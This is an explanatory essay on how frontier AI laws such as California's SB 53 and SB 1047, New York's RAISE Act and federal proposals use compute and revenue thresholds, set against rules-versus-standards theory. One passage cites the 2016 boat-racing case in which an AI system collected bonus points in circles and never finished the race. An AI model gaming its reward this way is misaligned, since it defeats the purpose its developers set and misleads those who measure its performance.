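# Fixed triggers and official discretion in frontier AI laws

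## Rules, standards and the laws compared

A law against dangerous driving can take two forms. Under a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, drivers know in advance what counts as too fast, and an officer with a radar gun can quickly establish a breach. An order to "drive safely" covers much more, including driving in fog, on bald tyres or half asleep, but drivers cannot know exactly what it requires until a court reviews a particular journey. Since 2023 governments in the United States and the European Union have used both forms to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some duties in these laws begin when a measurement, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, exceeds a threshold, while others begin when somebody judges a risk to be unreasonable.

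A speed limit is a rule, often called a bright-line rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1997) says the difference is entirely one of timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. For water pollution, a rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide, after a spill, whether the substance was hazardous. Kaplow adds that the difference is one of degree. If everyone expects the court to follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the standard works almost exactly like a rule that contains the study's results. A phrase like "reasonable care" in an AI law could likewise come to work like a rule if courts relied on a published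 technical code.

Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose whether and how to act. A standard still binds the person who applies it. A judge who finds that someone drove unsafely must find a breach, but a police officer who sees the same driving may just give a warning. California's SB 53, the first American state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, imposes a duty and grants discretion within a few lines of each other. The copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides that the state's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from members of the public. The office would therefore not breach that provision by leaving an alarming tip from the public unread.

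Rules lead to predictable errors. A speed limit of 65 is over-inclusive because it catches a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road, and under-inclusive because it misses a driver doing 60 in thick fog. Both errors arise because speed is only a proxy for danger, a measurable substitute for what the law is meant to prevent. The American frontier AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, as a similar proxy. In the findings at the head of SB 53, California's legislators conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might then need a further law. They accepted this gap to spare small companies the burden.

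Kaplow warns against assuming that standards are subtle and rules crude. Tax codes are rules, and they draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked only what a fair tax payment was. Courts also have limited time to weigh the factors that a standard lets them consider. On this view, a compute threshold is blunt because it rests on a single quantity. Legislators could have added twenty more conditions and still have had a rule, though it would have taken more work to write.

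### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger is a fact that, once established, brings a legal duty or power into force. Readers can analyze a trigger by asking who the law covers, what event counts, what duty or power follows, and who decides that the event has occurred.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations, and the statute lists four kinds of event that count as critical safety incidents. The company decides at first whether an incident has occurred, because it is usually the only party able to notice. If the state's Attorney General later believes that a company failed to report an incident, the Attorney General can sue, and a judge then decides whether one occurred.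 The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

California's SB 1047, which preceded SB 53 and never became law, had a different kind of trigger. It combined a rule for who was covered with a standard for what they could release, so neither label alone describes it adequately. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) sets coverage by numbers, initially more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It then bars a developer from releasing a model if there is "an unreasonable risk" that the model will cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would have judged that risk before release, and a court might have judged it again afterwards, perhaps after a disaster.

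The bill also required developers to turn its standard into specific rules. Each had to write a safety protocol with compliance requirements stated objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. SB 53 keeps a version of this requirement. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must write, publish and comply with their own "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

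The last of the four parts, who decides, is easy to overlook. In his 1997 survey, Kaplow finds that self-reporting, which many tax and environmental laws rely on, tends to be efficient where the regulated party can learn the facts much more cheaply than the government can, as a company watching its own model plainly can. But under such laws, finer legal distinctions lead some people to gather information only to work out how best to report, without improving their behaviour. A company given a long and intricate definition of an incident may spend its first days with lawyers, deciding whether it has had one. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) leaves the company somewhat less room for this, because the deadline can also run from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

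### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic analysis of the choice between the two forms. It compares their costs at three stages: when lawmakers write the law, when people work out how it applies to something they plan to do, and when a court applies it to something they did. A rule usually costs more to write, since lawmakers have to investigate the subject and settle the content in advance. A standard costs more at the other two stages, because each person or court applying it has to work out the content again.

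Let W be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, s the saving each time somebody consults or applies it, and n the number of times that happens. The rule is cheaper when

n × s > W.

Suppose a rule takes 10 more units of effort to write than a standard and saves 2 units each time it is applied. The extra effort is recovered after 5 cases. If only 3 cases ever arise, the rule saves 6 units, less than the extra effort of writing it, but over 50 cases it saves 100. Speed limits apply to far more cases than that, since millions of drivers consult them every day, and hardly anyone would replace them with a general order to take care.

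Frontier AI looks at first like the opposite case. Perhaps a dozen companies train models at this scale, and disasters as large as those the laws address (in SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) should be rare. If a court had to decide only once in ten years whether a developer had been careless, a detailed code defining carelessness would yield 2 units of benefit for the 10 spent on it. Lawmakers would very likely also have had to rewrite the code in the meantime.

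But n is the number of times the law is used, and most uses have nothing to do with a disaster. Developers have to check whether the law covers a model every time they plan a large training run or a release. If twelve companies each check twice a year, the law is used 24 times a year, and a fixed rule on coverage makes up its 10 units in about eleven weeks. The same arithmetic supports using a rule to decide who is covered and a standard to judge whether a developer's conduct before a disaster was good enough. SB 1047 roughly follows this division, though its drafters may have chosen compute simply because people can count it.

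A fixed test probably also saves less per use than it seems to, because applying it still takes some work. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to prepare a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue, their connections to New York and any possible exceptions.

Kaplow's second concern was how rules and standards affect people's conduct. People are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, and this effect can outweigh everything in the sums above. Imagine a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm, and a clear rule that makes it 2 percentage points less likely. The expected gain is 20 units, twice the cost of writing the rule, even if no case ever reaches a court. So the rarity of disasters is not enough to show that standards are better. It is harder to say how much a clear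 rule would change the behaviour of AI companies. Unlike an ordinary motorist, a company with half a billion dollars in revenue has lawyers on hand and may learn what a standard requires nearly as well as it would learn a rule.

Kaplow describes complicated rules on which roads may carry hazardous loads. Nearly every driver ignores them, but the few who regularly haul such loads learn them, and that is enough for the rules to work. An intricate rule for a dozen AI developers could be worth having for the same reason.

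Standards are also harder to apply in a field with few cases. A standard usually becomes more like a rule as courts apply it, because once a court has held that a certain precaution was necessary, everyone in the business knows it is required. Courts have developed negligence law over centuries of accidents, but they might not issue their first judgment on a duty of reasonable care in frontier AI for years. Until then, developers, insurers and officials would have to guess what the duty requires.

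All of this assumes that lawmakers can work out the right content for a rule if they put in enough effort. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, questions whether they can. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are in their infancy, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It concludes that policymakers should begin with high-level principles, have regulators closely monitor how companies follow them, urgently build up the regulators' capacity, and move towards specific rules later. A detailed rule written too early would become outdated and reward box-ticking.

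The argument is good if regulators do watch closely, but New York's experience suggests that this is difficult. The state's new office for administering the RAISE Act got its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). An office of that size can check whether a company has filed a document on time, but it would struggle to judge whether a new model's safeguards were adequate. A legislature might therefore reasonably choose rules because it lacks the staff for anything else, even if it agrees with the paper that nobody yet knows what the best rules are.

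Kaplow's comparison leaves out several things that matter for AI, including the time it takes to apply a standard. In an emergency, that delay may matter more than the legal fees. His analysis also concerns penalties for past conduct, and he notes in the 1997 survey that it would need changes for decisions that govern future conduct, such as an injunction or a licence. An order to take a dangerous model offline is also a decision about future conduct.

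The model includes the benefits of advance notice, which makes legal advice cheaper and improves compliance, but many people value notice because they think it unfair to punish someone under a test whose content that person could not have known. California's legislators gave advance notice some weight of its own. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and to consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

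The model also leaves out distrust of officials. It assumes an honest adjudicator who applies the standard correctly at some cost. Someone who fears that a regulator will treat a favoured company leniently, or a critic of the governor harshly, may prefer a cruder rule because it leaves the regulator less to decide. The rule offers only partial protection, since an official usually still decides whether to sue.

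### The laws and their status in December 2026

Six measures recur in the debate. Two of them have no legal force today, and two more take effect at the start of 2027.

| Measure | Dates and status | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US federal) | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans and safety-test results to the federal government |
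| SB 1047 (California) | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Developers would have had to take reasonable care against critical harms and withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
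| SB 53 (California) | Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework; all frontier developers must report critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours and registration for large developers |
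| SB 315 (Illinois) | The governor signed it in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with independent audits of compliance |

California dropped the open-ended duties in SB 1047 when it took up the subject again with SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for an approach based on empirical study of where AI systems were heading, and a working group of experts produced a report. The 2025 bill omitted the mandatory shutdown capability, the safety duties that applied before training, the annual audits, and penalties that could reach 30 percent of a model's compute cost for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It also omitted the general duty of reasonable care. In SB 53's findings, the legislature still says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings are not binding.

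New York followed a similar path in less time. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments. The law firm Wiley's summary of the amended act, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists California's computing power and revenue thresholds and maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million. It does not list a ban on deployment among the key requirements.

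SB 1047 and the first RAISE text both set a standard for when a model was too dangerous to release. The enacted laws did not replace that standard with a fixed rule, such as a test score above which release is illegal. They mostly require developers to publish how they would decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, to follow what they have published, and to report when something goes wrong. Danger is now judged under the company's own framework instead of in court, and the fixed parts of the law determine which companies must have a framework and how quickly reports are due.

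New York officials still have some power to add rules. DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to lead enforcement of the Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the unit as part of a more coordinated effort than states had attempted before. In Illinois, SB 315 will also give outside auditors a role, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* identifies as the main difference between that law and its counterparts.

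New York adopted California's numbers, and so did a Utah bill, HB 286. The Utah bill set the same threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Kaplow's terms, copying lowers W, since the second legislature to adopt a rule has little work left in writing it. But if 10^26 turns out to be the wrong number, every legislature that adopted it will have to correct it separately.

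The main uncertainty about the state laws' future is that Congress could still override them. As of early December 2026, it had passed no comprehensive AI statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts over the preceding year at preemption, in which federal law displaces state law: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The order, which President Trump signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state laws contain.

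That clause is now changing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline under which state laws "more protective" than the federal one would survive. This softer version is more likely now that Democrats have won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. However, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form the new majority's work on AI would take. "More protective" is itself a standard. A court could easily apply it to New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one, but would find it harder to rank a state law that requires an outside audit against a federal law that requires fuller publication.

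## Compute and revenue thresholds that decide who is covered

California, New York, Illinois and the House bill all start from the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company planning a large model must do much the same calculation whichever law ends up applying to it. The threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, the order used it as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write a fuller technical definition.

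### Estimating training compute

Most estimates of training compute begin with a "dense" model, one in which every parameter (an adjustable number that the model learns) helps to process every token (a word or piece of a word). The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change afterwards takes about four more, which makes six.

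Training a model with 300 billion parameters (3×10^11) on 60 trillion tokens (6×10^13) takes 1.08×10^26 operations by the formula, 8 percent over the threshold. With 55 trillion tokens, the same model would take 9.9×10^25, just under it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N is roughly the number in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so the total parameter count is a poor guide to whether a law applies.

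The statutes' compute thresholds count total operations, not operations per second, though people often confuse the two. Even *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, describes the threshold in operations "per second". Speed only determines how soon a run reaches the threshold. If 30,000 chips each complete 4×10^14 useful operations a second, together they pass 10^26 operations after about 96 days.

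A developer can calculate its training compute months ahead, because it has to choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts in order to reserve chips and collect data. Nobody can measure what the model can do until much later. This allows SB 53 to cover anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of training, when its model has no useful abilities yet.

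Compute used after the main training run also counts. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive, the total includes any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and "other material modifications". A model that uses 9×10^25 operations in its main run and 2×10^25 in reinforcement learning reaches 1.1×10^26, and it becomes a frontier model about halfway through the reinforcement learning. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) why later training matters more than it used to. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99 percent of compute went into the main run. By mid-2025, they report, industry observers put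 the later stages at 10 to 20 percent.

The Act is less clear about companies that fine-tune another company's model. A start-up might download a model that took 2×10^26 operations to train and add 10^24 of its own. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the compute count includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount, and the start-up has used one percent of it. The more natural reading is that the start-up has no obligations under the Act, although no court has confirmed this.

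Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a definition has to settle. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, and a legislature could count or exclude the computing that produced it. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier saved copy, so some work is done twice. A future model might keep learning after release, so its "training" might never end. SB 53 does not mention any of these issues. They hardly matter for a model at 10^27 operations, but the example above was only 8 percent over the threshold, and any one of them could move it below. Companies near the threshold can therefore choose the accounting that suits them. Two states with identical wording could also resolve these questions differently.

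### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

SB 1047 also used compute, but different versions of the bill combined it with different criteria. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the performance test and required both more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million.

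Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | May 2024 text ("or") | Final text ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10^26 operations, costing $280 million | Covered | Covered |
| 2×10^26 operations, costing $90 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 5×10^25 operations, performing like a 2024 model trained with 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |

A law can cover more models when its tests are joined by "or" than when they are joined by "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* links the May text to a concern that the law would miss capable models as training became more efficient, and the final text to a concern that it would cover cheap models as computing prices fell. The final text also dropped a standard from the definition, so a developer below 10^26 would no longer have had to predict how its model would compare with those of 2024.

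The bill included the $100 million cost floor by June. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), committee staff cited the floor in response to fears about small companies and stressed that only new legislation could change it. By contrast, a state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027.

The price of computing determines whether the $100 million cost floor would have excluded a model that crossed the compute threshold. Suppose a chip completes 4×10^14 useful operations a second. Then 10^26 operations take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million, so a model just over the compute threshold also meets the cost test. At any price below about $1.44 an hour, the same model costs less than $100 million and falls outside the law.

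More generally, if r is the number of useful operations per chip per second and p is the price per chip-hour in dollars, $100 million buys

3,600 × r × 10^8 / p operations.

The final text covered a model only if its training compute exceeded both this amount and 10^26. At $2 an hour the formula gives 7.2×10^25, which is below the compute threshold, so the cost test excludes no additional models. At $1 it gives 1.44×10^26, so models between 10^26 and 1.44×10^26 are not covered. Doubling r while the price stays at $2 gives the same result, so faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones.

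The bill required developers to use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as they "reasonably assessed" it. A company that owned its chips would therefore have used a notional rental price, and its electricity bill and researchers' salaries would not have counted. The dollar floor would also have risen with inflation each year from 2026. After 3 percent inflation, the floor would have been $103 million and the break-even price $1.48 an hour. Falling computing prices and the rising floor would both have taken models out of the law's coverage.

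Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The $10 million threshold was added after the June text. The legislature also put it into the definition of a "derivative", the category for smaller modifications. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5 million was therefore neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably a drafting error, because cheap fine-tuning is an obvious way for a stranger to remove a model's safeguards.

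### Compute first, then revenue

SB 53 replaced the threshold based on a model's cost with one based on the company's revenue. According to the 2025 committee analysis, the sponsors wanted to put stricter duties on companies with the resources to meet them. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million, and raising it to $500 million was one of several late concessions to the bill's opponents.

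| SB 53 | Frontier developer, revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on releasing a model | Basic facts such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
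| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from using models internally | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same, and nothing false about following its own framework |
| Safety staff who raise concerns | No retaliation | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
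| Civil penalties | The penalty clause does not mention these developers | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalty limit in the last row considerably weakens the lower tier. A smaller frontier developer that ignores the 15-day deadline breaks the law, but the Attorney General can collect a penalty only from large frontier developers. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue a company of either size, but the other duties on smaller developers depend mostly on their willingness to comply.

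Revenue is easy to check because accountants already measure it and tax authorities examine it. But it can understate a company's resources, because AI companies can raise and spend billions of dollars before they sell much. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in sales could train the most capable model in the world, and California would not require it to have a framework. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if the laboratory's sales jumped to $2 billion in 2027, it would remain in the lower tier until January 2028.

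New York's original test would have treated that laboratory differently. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first RAISE text combined a similar training threshold with a floor of $100 million in computing costs, and also covered some models distilled from larger ones. The March 2026 amendment removed the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models, and adopted California's revenue line. This change helped an investor-funded laboratory with a $300 million computing bill but little revenue, and hurt a profitable conglomerate that could train a frontier model for $90 million.

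The two states' duties largely match at each tier, but *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists some remaining differences in coverage. RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no express territorial limit. Only New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, so a university that used enough computing power would be a frontier developer in California. Large developers in New York must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it operates without a current filing.

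Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's thresholds, according to Maldonado. So did the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that two House members released on 4 June 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the draft as a request for comments before any formal introduction. Its main duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists publishing safety information and reporting incidents among those duties. It also describes provisions on independent verification organisations and a three-year limit on state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this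 limit could displace all three states' frontier laws.

The draft never had legal force, and the FRONTIER Act seems to have superseded it. A federal definition could matter in California even if Congress left the state laws in force. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's thresholds, it must align them with any federal definition, as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

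### Newsom's objection to size

Governor Newsom appeared to reject this whole approach to coverage when he vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He added, "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

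These complaints call for different remedies. If small models are dangerous, a law should cover more of them, which would put duties on the companies that the $100 million floor protected. If large models are often used for harmless work, a law should depend on how people use them. Newsom did not say how a legislature should do both.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that without it the companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported. This is a fair answer to anyone who would wait for a perfect test, since a law that misses small models still does more than no law, but it does not address the concern about false security. The June 2024 committee analysis had included a more specific defence, that the bill concerned models so advanced that none was yet known, and that a company able to spend $100 million on computing could afford a risk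 assessment.

Others objected to the alternative of regulating how AI is used. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in his blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build unsafe systems, rules about what people do with them will be unenforceable. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such rules can easily cover too much. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI used in decisions affecting jobs, loans and other services. Under the bill, a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because the site's algorithm helped decide who saw the advertisement.

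A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold, still exempted small models and added a revenue test that made size count for more. The objection in his veto message, that small models can also be dangerous, applies just as strongly to SB 53, and the legislature practically admitted this in its findings. His expert working group had advised against relying on any single measure and had asked for a way to replace the measures if they stopped working. SB 53 provides only an annual recommendation to the legislature. The biggest change from SB 1047 was the burden on covered companies. Wrongly covering a model under SB 1047 could have delayed its release, while wrongly covering one under SB 53 requires little more of a smaller developer than publishing a web page and reporting disasters, so an inaccurate proxy is easier to defend.

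### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want lawmakers to decide coverage by company rather than by model. Their sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. Regulators could then examine a covered company's activities as a whole, whatever the size of any one model.

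Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. American law regulates medicines product by product, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Much of financial regulation applies to the institution, because a bank's failings can make a sound financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking, since a widely used model needs continuous monitoring against new attacks and its safety depends on the organisation running it.

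Some dangers at an AI company do not come from any model above a threshold. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for misuse. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a powerful autonomous model that lacks sensitive information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. A law that covers only the powerful model would miss the danger of combining them.

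A company-based law also has less need to define a "new" model. Developers update their systems constantly, and a legislature would struggle to say which updates deserve a new safety report. SB 53 requires one for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything they are training or running, and report separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk.

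SB 53 already goes some way towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's design. Compute and revenue decide who must have a framework, but the framework has to address the company's security, governance and internal use of models. The whistleblower protections go further, covering safety staff who warn of catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan call hybrids of this kind a sensible intermediate step.

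The paper's preferred trigger, spending on advanced AI research, would catch the investor-funded laboratory that SB 53's revenue test leaves in the lower tier. But regulators would then have to count dollars instead of computing operations, which is also difficult. A large technology company whose engineers work on both advanced AI and advertising would have to decide how much of their pay counts. Under the sample text, coverage also depends on whether research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing abilities comparable to human cognition, a standard that requires judgment. Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The paper responds that courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that any attempt would be conspicuous with so few companies at the frontier. That seems right for deliberate evasion, but it does not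 help with honest disputes about accounting.

The proposal works worst for a small company with a dangerous model. For example, a firm of forty people could train a model on the genetic sequences of viruses, using 10^24 operations, and the model could be very good at suggesting how to make a virus spread more easily. On the earlier assumptions, training would take about 700,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million. The company-based law would not apply, because the firm spends far less than $1 billion. SB 53 would not cover the model either, because it used a hundredth of the threshold compute and because a frontier model must be trained on broad data for general use. The final SB 1047 would not have covered it. Even the May version, with its broader "or", compared models by general performance, and a virus model would probably score badly on a general test.

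Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one, so the order would have covered smaller biological models. This worked because officials had identified a specific danger in advance and could describe the data involved. The lower threshold would also have covered harmless models for drug discovery, and it would not have covered a general-purpose model fine-tuned on a modest amount of virology. None of the three state laws copied this threshold.

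Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and they have no "very good answer" for the rest. They think regulating the largest developers would still be necessary, because those developers would go on creating new risks and because somebody has to find out what the most advanced systems can do. If large companies discover a dangerous capability first and have to disclose it, a government may get some warning before small firms can reproduce it. That depends on the danger appearing at the frontier first, which is plausible for general-purpose models but much less so for a specialised model that costs $1.4 million. If many people had such models, Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider strict limits on possession, but they fear these would threaten personal liberty and might fail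 without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

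## How compute thresholds go out of date and can be avoided

The state laws miss the virus model because it is specialised. They will also miss more and more general-purpose models, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) describes the compute threshold in SB 53 as a proxy for a model's sophistication "and therefore its risk". Treating compute as a proxy for risk in this way assumes that more training compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model is more dangerous.

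A compute threshold relies on two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to danger, and their errors compound. Suppose nine in ten models above the threshold are highly capable, and one in three highly capable models could contribute to a catastrophe. Then only about three in ten models above the threshold pose the danger that worried legislators. The first inference has better evidence. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues find in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that training compute corresponds to performance, with occasional surprising leaps, but concede that it does not track every risk. Much of their case for compute is practical, since outsiders can verify it after training and it costs so much that small companies and universities rarely come near the threshold.

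Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which were easier to program than winning. The system learned to drive in circles collecting the same bonuses and never finished the race. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses this example to explain a similar failure in law, and calls a rule "misspecified" when the proxy it relies on does not serve the rule's purpose.

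A proxy such as a compute threshold can fail without anyone trying to evade it. In 1992 Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, so it imposed royalties on digital recording equipment. The law was obsolete within six years. Its definition left out recordings on computer hard drives, and a federal appeals court later held that it didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from hard drives. People can also deliberately exploit a law's wording. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. Updating a compute threshold can help a law keep up with ordinary progress, but preventing deliberate avoidance usually requires a better definition.

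### Drift in both directions

If efficiency improves g-fold each year, then after t years a developer needs only

10^26 / g^t

operations to get what once took 10^26. The right value of g is uncertain, so the table tries two.

| Years later | Operations needed if g = 3 | Operations needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |
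| 4 | 1.2×10^24 | 7.7×10^22 |

On the earlier assumptions about chips and a price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. After two years, reaching the same ability would cost about $15 million if g is 3 and under $4 million if g is 6, even if chips became no cheaper. Executive Order 14110 is now a little over three years old, so developers today might need only 3.3×10^24 operations if g is 3, or 4×10^23 if g is 6, to match the ability that 10^26 operations would have produced when the order was issued.

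*The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the measured cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021, a 200-fold drop, or about 3.8-fold a year. Some of the drop came from cheaper hardware. The article assumes that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would account for a factor of four and leave a factor of 50 for better methods, or about 2.7 a year. The rate for frontier language models could be quite different, since writing software or planning an experiment is so unlike classifying images.

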